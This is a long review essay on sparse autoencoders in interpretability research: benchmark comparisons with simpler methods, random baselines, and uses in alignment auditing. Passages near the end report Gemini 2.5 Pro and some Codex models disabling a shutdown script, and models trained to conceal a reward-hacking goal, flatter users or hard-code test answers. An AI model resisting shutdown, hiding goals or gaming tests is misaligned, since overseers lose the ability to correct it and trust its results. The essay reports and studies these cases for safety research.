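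The baseline, RMU, fine-tunes a model to disturb its activations on the unwanted subject while preserving them on other text. When it intervened on several latents at once, the SAE method made the newer model forget about as much as RMU did. It damaged answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography more than RMU did, but it seemed to disturb the model's predictions on ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that the approach could succeed only with major changes to SAEs or to the way of intervening on them.

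They also tested whether the dictionary's directions mattered, by using the biology latents only to decide when to intervene and then pushing the activation along the direction of another latent chosen at random. On the newer model this worked much less well, so the biology directions themselves contributed to the effect. On the older model the random directions worked just as well. The SAE had served there as a detector of biology text, and almost any large push would have disrupted the answer.

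The test is therefore better evidence against one way of intervening than against SAEs in general. Within months, *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) made a more favourable claim in its title. However, neither replacing latent values nor applying the large push changes the model's weights. Farrell and colleagues point out that the knowledge is therefore still there for anyone who has the model and can switch the intervention off.

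### Random networks and partly random SAEs

The comparison with random directions is one example of a general check, in which researchers replace part of the system with random numbers and measure the score again. If the score hardly changes, a high score is not evidence that the SAE has found something the language model learned.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, by Heap, Lawson and colleagues, applies this check to the language model. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of a similar size. As a control, they also fed a trained model pure noise in place of its usual token representations, so that the same word had a different representation each time it appeared. They computed interpretability scores for 100 latents from each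 SAE.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, which may be why Anthropic found a clear difference in its one-layer model in 2023. One possible explanation for the overlap is that text is sparse, since any given word is absent from most sentences. A random network may pass this structure on, and an SAE can then recover it even though the network has learned nothing.

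Heap and colleagues found that the latents themselves differed between trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas, while in random models latents stayed tied to one token or a few. The SAEs had therefore picked up a real difference between the networks that did not show up in the standard scores. The paper's later title accordingly blames the metrics.

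In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE in three different ways. In the first version, the directions in the dictionary were random and stayed fixed during training. In the second, the directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points. In the third, the encoder was random, so chance largely determined which texts activated each latent. Training set the rest of the SAE in all three versions.

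They compared these with normal SAEs on the field's standard measures. One is sparse probing, which tests how well one latent or a few can identify a concept such as the language of a text. Another is a causal editing test called RAVEL. In this test, researchers change latents so that the model places Paris in Japan, for example, and check that it still believes Parisians speak French. For one popular design, BatchTopK, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the average scores were:

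| SAE | Variation explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Random directions, fixed | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random directions, limited movement | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder, fixed | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose directions could move a little. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the dictionary's size explains the probing results. Among 73,728 latents, some are likely to track almost any concept by chance, and the test picks out the best ones.

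The claim in the paper's summary that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. It compares the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure, but no single baseline did well on all of them. Fixed random directions came within 0.03 of the trained SAE on probing with one latent, but were far behind on causal editing. The researchers' statistical tests, which covered three layers in two models, favoured the trained SAEs in all 30 comparisons of variation explained, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each test used only three training runs per SAE, so some of the differences in the other comparisons may also be real.

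The baseline with limited movement is also less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Let r be a random starting direction of length 1 and f the direction of a real concept, also of length 1 and at right angles to r. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f has length 1 too. Its similarity to r is 0.8, which satisfies the limit, and its similarity to f is 0.6. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The SAE could therefore learn a good deal about real concepts while staying within the limit. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, the highest possible similarity to f fell to 0.31. The causal editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681, and the score for probing with one latent fell from 0.659 to 0.637.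 Both scores remained fairly high, which supports the researchers' main point that these measures respond only weakly to what an SAE has learned.

Their experiments with artificial activations are more direct, because the true features are known. When some features were far more common than others, even TopK, the best of the four designs, missed more than half of the features. In an easier version, where every feature was equally common, it found 99.9%. BatchTopK, a close relative, found three features out of 3,200. Sparse dictionaries can recover the true features under favourable conditions, but small differences in design can determine whether they do.

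On real activations, partly random TopK SAEs again performed nearly as well as fully trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage was specific to the artificial data. But if, as they argue, the standard measures cannot reliably distinguish a trained SAE from a partly random one, those measures might also fail to show that TopK had found more of the real features.

### Method, version or metric

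The experiments with random parts weaken the evidence from the high interpretability and reconstruction scores that researchers used to compare SAEs with one another in the boom years. They do not give a reason to discount the SAEs' losses to simpler methods on practical tasks. A classifier's success at catching harmful requests does not depend on a theory of what a latent is, so the linear probe's advantage there is real even if every interpretability score is worthless. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation and not a verdict on SAEs, and recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also report scores for partly random versions. Researchers still use the old measures. In October 2026, for example, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* reported results for SAEs on sparse probing and RAVEL.

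The evidence that the poor results came from particular versions is strongest for steering, where better labels and better ways of choosing latents improved the results without any change to the SAEs. The evidence is weaker for probing. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the differences between individual SAEs. More than a year of design work had made little measurable difference to a task that many people expected SAEs to help with. These results give no particular reason to expect a much better design soon, though one could still appear.

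None of the tests shows that the method itself must fail, because nobody had a perfect SAE to test. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest a partial test using models trained on board games, where researchers know many of the relevant features, such as the position of each piece. Researchers could build one classifier from the known features and another from an SAE's latents, then compare both with a linear probe on unfamiliar positions. If the known features beat the probe but the SAE did not, the problem would be the SAE, and better training might fix it. If the known features also failed to beat the probe, even a perfect SAE would not help with that kind of task. Kantamneni and colleagues consider this a real possibility, since even the model's true concepts might give a classifier only a mild advantage.

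## Could the decisive tests have come sooner?

AxBench, the probing comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, and the work on harmful requests by Smith and colleagues did most to change researchers' minds about SAEs. They appeared between January and March 2025, 15 to 18 months after *Towards Monosemanticity* set off the boom. Much of the work in between was avoidable if researchers could have run similar tests with little effort in late 2023. But if the tests needed SAEs and software that only the boom produced, that work was partly necessary to make them possible.

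### The early warnings

After October 2023, the companies mainly wanted to know whether SAEs would work on larger models. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, describes an earlier major concern that the method might not scale and so would be of no practical use for safety. Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals in the first half of 2024 were to scale SAEs and to do more basic science on them. Researchers could achieve both goals without comparing an SAE with a simpler method.

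One such comparison already existed. In February 2024, *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu, Potts and colleagues, 2024) introduced the causal editing test that others later used to grade SAEs, and applied it to Llama 2 7B, an open language model. Each edit replaces part of the activation for one subject, such as Paris, with the corresponding part for another subject. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

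On cities, people and other subjects that were not in the methods' training data, the SAE scored 48.6%. Swapping the whole activation scored 40.5%, a supervised probe 48.8%, and a method that selects individual neurons 52.2%. Huang and colleagues' own method scored 60.1%. The two best methods had been trained on examples of the edits that the test required, which put the SAE at a disadvantage. The SAE had also been trained on only 100,000 sentences for each type of subject, whereas Bricken and colleagues had used 8 billion activations. A supporter of SAEs could reasonably have blamed this particular SAE rather than the method.

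The best-known early warning came three months later. On 5 May 2024 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, which turned out to be the study of Claude 3 Sonnet. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a page on a prediction market, preserves the full list. When the paper came out on 21 May, Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII*, judged which of them had come true:

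| What the paper would include | Casper's probability | Included? |
|---|---|---|
| People judging whether the texts that activate a latent have something in common | 99% | Yes |
| Raising or lowering hand-picked latents to test what they do | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of a useful kind of task | 80% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning a model through its latents, with better results than LoRA | 20% | No |
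| Removing unforeseen harmful abilities by running the model through an SAE that never trained on them | 20% | No |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No |
| Detecting unusual inputs by their high reconstruction error | 15% | No |
| Making a model more robust by training it while disturbing its latents | 10% | No |
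| Making arbitrary edits to a model, not chosen to suit the SAE | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − p points for each item it included and −p for each item it did not, where p was the probability he had given that item. The paper scored −0.74, and he concluded that it had fallen short of his expectations. The total equals the number of items the paper included, 3, minus the number he expected, 3.74, so the shortfall was less than one item. If the seven harder items were independent, his probabilities implied about a one-in-three chance that the paper would include none of them.

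Of the items on Casper's list, Anthropic reported only the three he had considered likely. He had pointed out that these three had precedents and that none of them would show that SAEs could compete with other techniques. This doesn't show that SAEs would have failed at the rest, since the predictions were about what Anthropic would choose to report. Casper wrote that he did not think SAE research was misguided. He wanted Anthropic to start with a fixed set of edits, attempt them with SAEs, and compare the results with those of existing methods. He conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult because an SAE takes so much computing power before it can be used.

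Some readers thought he was too harsh. One replied that it was important to know whether the method scaled, and that independent researchers could run the other experiments but couldn't test scaling. This division of labour was sensible, except that outsiders did not have Anthropic's SAEs for Claude, though they could still learn something from the examples in the paper. Another commenter looked at a latent that Anthropic had labelled as the danger of advanced AI and found that some passages plainly about that subject activated it only weakly. Anyone who used the latent to detect such passages would therefore have to set the threshold close to zero or miss some of them. The same commenter complained that Anthropic had changed a latent for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) without checking the effect on existing sycophancy tests.

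Traders on Manifold bet on whether researchers would achieve at least eight of the ten items by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to "no". This is little evidence of how close anyone came, because the threshold required at least five of the seven harder items, and the organiser presumed the answer and invited objections.

Potts's public warning followed in August 2024. In September, *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (Chaudhary and Geiger, 2024) tested whether four public SAEs could separate the model's knowledge of which country a city is in from its knowledge of which continent. The SAEs struggled to do as well as individual neurons, and none came close to a supervised technique related to Huang and colleagues' method. When Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed the literature a few months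 later, they knew of only two studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task, this one and Farrell and colleagues' work on unlearning. They also knew of three successes, each a detailed study of a single example.

In December 2024 Nanda gave a talk subtitled "Assessing the evidence" at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. According to the abstract, it would cover how well SAEs worked and their biggest problems. Nanda, a leading supporter of SAEs, was publicly reassessing the method three months before his team announced its change of direction.

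Hendrycks thought the outcome was foreseeable, but even Casper, who had rightly complained that nobody had compared SAEs with baselines, expected SAEs to do well in such comparisons. In October 2024 he gave a 60% chance that the next big SAE paper from a leading company would fix a harmful behaviour as well as standard methods could. Nanda had recently opened a prediction market on whether SAEs would beat baselines on a practical task within a year. It stood at 63%, which Casper thought was too low.

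### Google DeepMind's account of its errors

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team wrote that it had made "significant tactical errors" in its SAE research. The team had hoped that SAEs would provide an interpretable description of any activation, but it felt that in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* it had learned little about whether they could.

The team had spent much of its effort on improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. For example, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues presented a design that improved this trade-off. But nobody knew how small the reconstruction error had to be before an SAE became useful. Suppose an SAE misses 20% of the variation in a model's activations, including the direction for harmful intent. A new design that misses only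 15% is better by the usual measure, but it is no better at catching harmful requests if it still misses that direction.

Nanda says the team got answers much faster once it stopped asking whether it was on track to find a complete interpretable description and started asking what it could do with SAEs. The team doubts it could otherwise have concluded confidently that SAEs were better at discovering new concepts than at finding known ones.

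These recollections come from people who now recommend proxy tasks, and they may undersell the earlier work. The first six months did help to establish that nothing broke when SAEs were scaled up, which had been the main worry in 2023. But the probing results support the team's main complaint. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* notes that newer designs had improved reconstruction at a given sparsity without clearly improving probing, and that most of the practical tests in SAEBench showed a similar pattern. For much of 2024, then, researchers were improving a metric that gave little indication of whether SAEs were useful.

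### Which tests had to wait

The tests differed in how much they owed to the boom:

| Test | Published | SAEs it used |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | February 2024 | One that they trained themselves |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | September 2024 | Four public SAEs for GPT-2 small |
| AxBench | January 2025 | Gemma Scope, with Neuronpedia's descriptions |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | February 2025 | Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, a similar collection |
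| Smith and colleagues | March 2025 | Gemma Scope, plus versions trained on chats |

AxBench could hardly have come much sooner, because its concepts came from the latents of Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released only at the end of July 2024. Potts's group was able to build the benchmark quickly and cheaply because DeepMind had already paid to train the SAEs.

Anthropic could have compared steering with a plain instruction when it released Golden Gate Claude in May 2024. It already had the model, the latents and the staff, so a small comparison would have taken almost no extra work. The public would then have seen the result alongside the demonstration that attracted so many people. Anthropic's follow-up, *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), came five months later and examined whether steering could reduce social biases.

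Probing needed less preparation. A comparison with linear probes needs only one SAE, a set of labelled examples and an open model. Gemma Scope contains hundreds of SAEs, and Potts's estimate of their total training cost implies an average of roughly $1,000 or less each, excluding the cost of running the language model and storing its activations. The comparison also didn't need the latest SAE design, since Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant gain over the original one of October 2023. However, they used SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues had trained for SAEBench. An SAE of the same design trained in late 2023 would probably have been worse, since Anthropic did not publish its improved training recipe until April 2024.

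The SAE had to be good for its loss to be convincing. When Smith and colleagues retrained their SAEs on chats, they also tried resetting some latents so they could learn new concepts, and adding prompts from the probing task to the training data. These variations made little difference, and the linear probes still did better. This made it much harder to blame the loss on the training data. A loss with a crude SAE in early 2024 would have been as easy to dismiss as Huang and colleagues' result.

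A hasty test might even have come out in favour of SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues posted results a few months before their paper, and describe the final ones as "substantially more negative". At first SAEs seemed to win on some datasets with many wrong labels. But the researchers had compared each method's best test scores, and the best of many scores is often partly luck. When they chose a method using validation data, as a real user would have to, they could not reliably pick the winner.

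Another apparent advantage of SAEs, the ability to expose flawed datasets, turned out to be shared by an ordinary classifier. In a collection of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one of the SAE latents that best told the two apart responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers then found that the ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Nanda suggested running an ordinary classifier over other text to see what it responded to. On 2.8 million tokens, it too was most active on punctuation. Without that check, the paper might have reported a unique advantage for SAEs.

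Researchers could probably have run a useful probing comparison by the spring or summer of 2024, nine months to a year before the comparisons that changed minds. It would not have settled the matter, but it would have given people designing new SAEs a better target than reconstruction while many newcomers were still choosing their topics.

### Proxy tasks, simple methods and time limits

Google DeepMind's remedy is for researchers to use proxy tasks and simple methods, and to limit how long they explore before checking whether they have found anything. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make a researcher more confident of progress towards the larger goal. It warns that any such task can mislead people who optimise it too hard. If the goal is to catch AI models that deceive people, a lie detector might do perfectly on a test in which the model first writes "I should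 lie now", yet fail on a model that deceives without announcing it. Researchers therefore have to keep checking that the task still measures progress towards the goal.

The case for simple methods rests partly on an experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Researchers gave the model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it could finish them. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt explicitly asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like resistance to human control. Before trying any technique on the model's activations, the researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. They changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, and the model then complied every time. Another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after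 the same fix.

For open-ended exploration, the team aims to check progress after two weeks. By then the researchers should have found a task on which their insight helps, even if they choose the task afterwards. If they haven't, they may extend the project once, ideally after discussing the decision with someone outside the project. Nanda says the purpose is to fail fast, because most lines of research lead nowhere.

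Two weeks would have been far too short for SAEs, which took months to scale up, and the team accepts that slower research needs longer limits. A realistic plan in October 2023 might have been to name two or three practical tasks, spend six months getting SAEs to work on a medium-sized model, and then run the comparison. That would have let the scaling work go ahead while setting a date to test what SAEs were useful for.

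Some successful researchers work differently. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic studied Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise when it is being tested. He finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and he is wary of focusing too much on them. Google DeepMind's team considers Lindsey's group unusually successful at exploratory work, but doubts that most researchers could safely work the same way.

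### Can discoveries be planned?

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify in advance by how they will be used. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how theories they had not yet invented would change the world, and considering only plans that might work within ten years. He expects such reasoning to steer people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity.

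The team had anticipated the objection and wrote that it might be true. Its members all want some curiosity-driven work in the field but disagree about how much it needs. They argue that researchers already do plenty of it because they enjoy it, so the next person to choose a project should probably pick something more practical. They add that knowing which ideas are great is harder than persevering with them. Another commenter replied to Ngo that the vast majority of the world's progress comes in modest steps.

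Ngo's examples also don't fit 2024 well. Many SAE researchers were trying to lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity rather than following their curiosity. A proxy task would have given them a more informative metric. His objection is stronger for the earliest work, such as Conjecture's 2022 toy experiments, which researchers might have abandoned if they had needed practical results within weeks.

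In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, an essay that Anthropic published in March 2024, Olah and Jermyn argue that scientists in a young field often begin with observations and learn only later what to measure. Biologists had to discover cells before doctors could count white blood cells. When researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, Olah and Jermyn say, a single number hides most of what is going on. They call it "Cargo-Cult Science" to measure something carefully when nobody has shown that it tracks the property of interest. In their own work, one change to SAE training looked promising in summary statistics, but when they inspected the latents, they found that the statistics were misleading.

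Google DeepMind's team later made a similar complaint about reconstruction error, but it was still working to reduce that error when this one appeared. The two sides propose different remedies. Olah and Jermyn would examine the latents more closely and trust a pattern, like the cells Robert Hooke drew from his microscope, if it was too intricate to be noise or to have come from some other source. They acknowledge that patterns from other sources can mislead. Some methods for explaining image classifiers produce striking pictures that mostly reflect the original image and reveal little about the network. Text can mislead in the same way, since SAEs also find interpretable latents in networks with random weights. Inspection alone would therefore not have shown how much of the structure came from the language model. Google DeepMind's team replies that a proxy task can be any falsifiable prediction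 that follows from an explanation, not only a narrow benchmark.

Later evidence gives some support to the worry about benchmarks. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the tests in SAEBench. Two of them, which measure the effect of removing selected latents, gave lower scores as training went on when many latents were removed. A researcher who trusted them would have concluded that training made SAEs worse. At another setting, scores on one of these two tests varied so much for the same SAE that two scores had to differ by 0.083 to be meaningfully different, although the average score was only 0.094. Chanin also trained four close variants of one design, three times each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction.

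The most reliable practical test in the audit was based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets, and an older probing test that used only five was noisier. Good benchmarks are therefore possible, though they take more work than the field had put into most of them. But Chanin's hardest comparisons were between nearly identical SAEs. Researchers could have used a much cruder test in 2024 to find out whether SAEs could compete with a plain instruction, because the difference AxBench eventually found was more than fivefold.

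## What the boom left behind

SAEs seldom beat simpler methods when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Most of their successes came when the latents led researchers to something nobody had thought to look for. The boom deserves less credit for these discoveries if simpler methods would also have led to them, and researchers later checked this in several of the best-known cases.

### Unexpected patterns in text

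Smith and colleagues had one clear success in their otherwise disappointing study of harmful requests. Through a latent for question marks, they discovered that only the harmless examples in their early training data contained questions. They are unsure whether they would have noticed this flaw using only linear probes.

However, Kantamneni and colleagues had exposed a similar flaw with an ordinary classifier. Smith and colleagues think that method would probably have worked for them too, given more time. The SAE was faster because its latents were ready to inspect.

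SAEs have a stronger record in social science. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked for features of a text that predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline. They trained small SAEs on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text. They then used a statistical procedure to pick the 20 latents that best predicted the outcome, and a language model to describe each one. Each description is a hypothesis, for example that headlines get more clicks if they mention surprise or shock. To test the hypotheses, they had a language model mark which ones applied to each text in a new set, then checked which still predicted the outcome in a regression that included all 20.

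A latent that predicts clicks is little use if its description is wrong, so Movva and colleagues worked out how much a poor description can cost. Let S(Z) be the difference in average outcome between texts on which the latent is active and all other texts. Let S(Ẑ) be the same difference for texts that fit the description. For outcomes between 0 and 1, they prove that

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ

where δ measures the mismatch. Suppose the latent is active on 10% of texts, the description also fits 10%, and 95% of each group belongs to the other. Then δ is 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, and a difference of 0.20 for the latent guarantees at least 0.14 for the description. If the overlap is only 80%, δ rises to 0.22 and the guarantee is worthless. The test on fresh texts is therefore essential.

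They compared their method with three others. NLParam trains a neural network to predict the outcome and has a language model label its neurons. BERTopic sorts texts into topics. HypoGeniC shows a language model some examples and asks it for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets, and the table shows how many were statistically significant:

| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress | Total | Cost for the speeches |
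|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 of 60 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 of 60 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 of 60 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 of 60 | $11.02 |

Some of the hypotheses also improved on earlier research. A well-known study of the speeches had listed phrases typical of each party, such as "oil companies" for Democrats. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses about the same speeches. Of these, 33 were significant, and 28 of those still predicted the speaker's party after the researchers accounted for the phrases. One was that the speaker criticises oil companies, which is easier to interpret than the phrase alone.

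This is good evidence that SAEs are useful for exploring large collections of text, but weaker evidence that the boom was necessary. Movva and colleagues did not need dictionaries with millions of latents. Their SAEs had only about a thousand latents each and trained quickly on a single graphics card, and the basic TopK design dates from 2014. However, they did borrow a way of preventing dead latents from OpenAI's 2024 work, and they might not have thought of using SAEs at all without the publicity.

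### What a model knows

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used SAEs to study why language models make things up. They found latents that track whether the model recognises a person or thing well enough to recall facts about it. Some indicate that the model does not recognise a particular athlete or film. Changing these latents affected whether a chat model refused to answer, even though the SAEs were trained on the version of the model that preceded chat training. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused an existing mechanism.

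A linear probe could probably detect the same distinction, since names of famous and invented athletes are easy to collect. But someone would first have had to suspect that the model represented whether it recognized a name. Google DeepMind's team, two of whose members worked on the study, later said the study mattered more as evidence that SAEs are good for exploration than for what it revealed about hallucination.

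### Differences between models

Developers often want to know how a new version of a model differs from the old one, without having to guess in advance what has changed. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, collected different models' answers to the same prompts and looked for latents that were active more often on one model's answers than on another's. *Towards Data-Centric Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier account of the project, compares the latents to tags on each text and reports that xAI's Grok 4 states its assumptions more carefully than other leading models. In the later paper, the SAE found bigger differences than two methods in which a language model compared the answers directly, and cost less.

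The advantage disappeared within two months. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) improved the language-model method and changed the scoring. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues objected that the earlier score mixed up how common a difference was with how reliably it identified the right model. A difference that appeared in 10% of answers and always pointed to the right model would score 0.10. So would one that appeared in every answer but pointed to the right model only 55% of the time (0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10).

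Kempf and colleagues scored the two properties separately on three pairs of models. The SAE method and the language-model method did about equally well on both, and their findings were about equally interesting. But the SAE method's descriptions were more superficial. When a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the language-model method produced the description "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The SAE method detected more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. Only the language-model method detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The SAE method was better at detecting an increase in mathematical notation.

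Neither method revealed that a third model had learned to assume its users were women, because the assumption rarely showed in its answers. The experiment applied the SAE only to text the models wrote, so it could not show whether SAEs are better at finding what a model represents internally but does not express.

### The auditing game

Alignment auditing is the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI model. In early 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue and conceal the goal of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring used to train it. They then challenged four teams to discover the goal, and three succeeded.

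SAEs initially looked like one of the best tools for this task, and Smith and colleagues counted the game among the few hopeful signs for the method. But Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning, was a good baseline. So the teams' success does not show that an auditor needs an SAE, at least when the training data is available to search.

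Marks thinks such results should change people's minds about more than SAEs. If a method that ignores the model's activations does as well as an SAE, the problem needed less interpretability than researchers had thought. If the rival is another interpretability method, SAEs deserve less credit, but the case for interpretability is no weaker. He treats linear probes like the first kind of method when researchers use them only as classifiers and learn nothing from the directions they find. By this standard, several of the SAE defeats from early 2025 also counted against competing interpretability methods.

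People can play the game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) describes replaying it with AI agents. A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time, and a system that pooled many agents' findings found it 42% of the time. In one run, an agent used interpretability tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it. Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may succeed less often on other models.

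Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool and ended each run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with only a chat window, and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used another language model to write varied snippets of text for the model under investigation to continue. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

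The SAE did help in one case. The agent had to discover that a model was sceptical of AI regulation. With chat alone, it succeeded in one of 16 runs. When latents about regulation and criticism of government guided its questions, it succeeded in eight, but three other tools raised the figure to 14 or 15.

Some of the failures were the agent's fault. One model wrote fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of programming problems, a useful clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A person might have done better. The agent also saw latents from only 50 generic prompts, which may not have brought out every behaviour. Even so, SAEs should have been at their best in a search for unknown behaviour, and tools that needed fewer resources did much better.

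### Tracing a computation

An SAE describes an activation at one point in a model but does not show how the model computed it. Transcoders, a variation on the SAE, help with this. A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder, but instead of rebuilding its own input, it takes the input of one component of the model and predicts that component's output. Researchers can therefore put it in place of the original component and follow the effect of one latent on another.

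Suppose a latent in an early layer has the value c₁ and adds the direction w to the activation, and a latent in a later layer reads the activation along the direction r. If researchers hold the model's attention pattern and its rescaling of activations fixed, the early latent's direct contribution to the later one is

c₁ × (w · r)

With c₁ = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and r = (1, 0.5), the contribution is 2 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 2. An attribution graph shows many such contributions. Its points are the words of the prompt, the active latents and the possible next words, and its arrows are the contributions between them. The graphs are very large, so researchers keep only the parts that matter most to the answer. Anthropic made the graphs simpler by using cross-layer transcoders, in which a latent can contribute directly to several later layers.

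Crosscoders extend the SAE by learning one dictionary for several layers or several models. When a crosscoder compares two models, each latent has a separate direction in each model. If the direction has length 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second, the latent mostly belongs to the first and may represent something the second lacks. Early studies typically compared a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) adapts the method to models with different internal designs.

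*Position* summarises two results from Anthropic's tracing work of 2025. One concerns a rhyming couplet whose lines end in "grab it" and "rabbit". Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" became active as soon as the model finished the first line. The model had apparently chosen its rhyme before starting the second line, and the researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. The other concerns the sum 36 + 59. One latent represented a last digit of 5, another represented a sum of roughly 40 and 50, and together they led to the answer 95.

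These findings depended on sparse dictionaries more than any of the others did. Anyone who already suspected that the model planned its rhymes could have trained a probe to look for "rabbit" at the end of the first line. But an attribution graph can suggest that idea in the first place, and it is readable only if a small number of understandable latents account for most of the computation.

The claims in the tracing studies are also more modest than what early SAE researchers hoped for. In the discussion of the March 2025 announcement, one researcher praised the studies for accepting that people may have to adjust the latents by hand, and for giving up the idea that the dictionary reveals the model's one true set of concepts. Smith and colleagues were less hopeful, judging that SAE-based methods, including transcoders and crosscoders, were unlikely to transform interpretability soon.

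### Use inside AI companies

Companies have used SAE research in some of their safety work, but there is little public evidence that it changed the results. Anthropic used its auditing agents to assess Claude Opus 4, and says that one with interpretability tools found notable behaviours. But the findings Anthropic detailed in its published assessment came from a different agent, which simply held hundreds of conversations with the model.

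The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 allowed a more direct comparison. Anthropic's researchers needed a direction representing the model's awareness that it was being tested, and according to Google DeepMind's team, SAEs did no better than a simple steering vector. Supporters of SAEs had hoped the method would supply cleaner directions for this kind of work.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used SAEs to investigate why a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour can start to behave badly in general. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to help explain puzzling failures of this sort. Sheshadri and colleagues cite the study as an example of SAEs exposing latents linked to problematic behaviour.

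### People, tools and standards

Many researchers who learned interpretability by working on SAEs later worked on competing methods. Aidan Ewart co-wrote one of the first SAE studies in 2023 and later co-wrote *AuditBench*. Adam Karvonen, who led the work on SAEBench, and Subhash Kantamneni, who co-led the probing comparison, helped develop activation oracles, which are language models that describe another model's activations in words. Activation oracles were one of the three tools that did better than the SAE on the model that was sceptical of AI regulation.

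It is hard to say how much of this is due to the boom, because anyone who spends a year working with activations learns how to store, compare and edit them, whether or not they train an SAE. The boom may have attracted people who would otherwise have worked on something else, but nobody has measured how many.

The free tools also remained useful after the enthusiasm faded. Sheshadri and colleagues did not need to train an SAE for their 70-billion-parameter model, because the interpretability company Goodfire had already released one. Movva and colleagues published their method as a software package that social scientists can install with a single command. Large collections such as Gemma Scope are less likely to stay useful, because they work only with particular models, which developers replace quickly.

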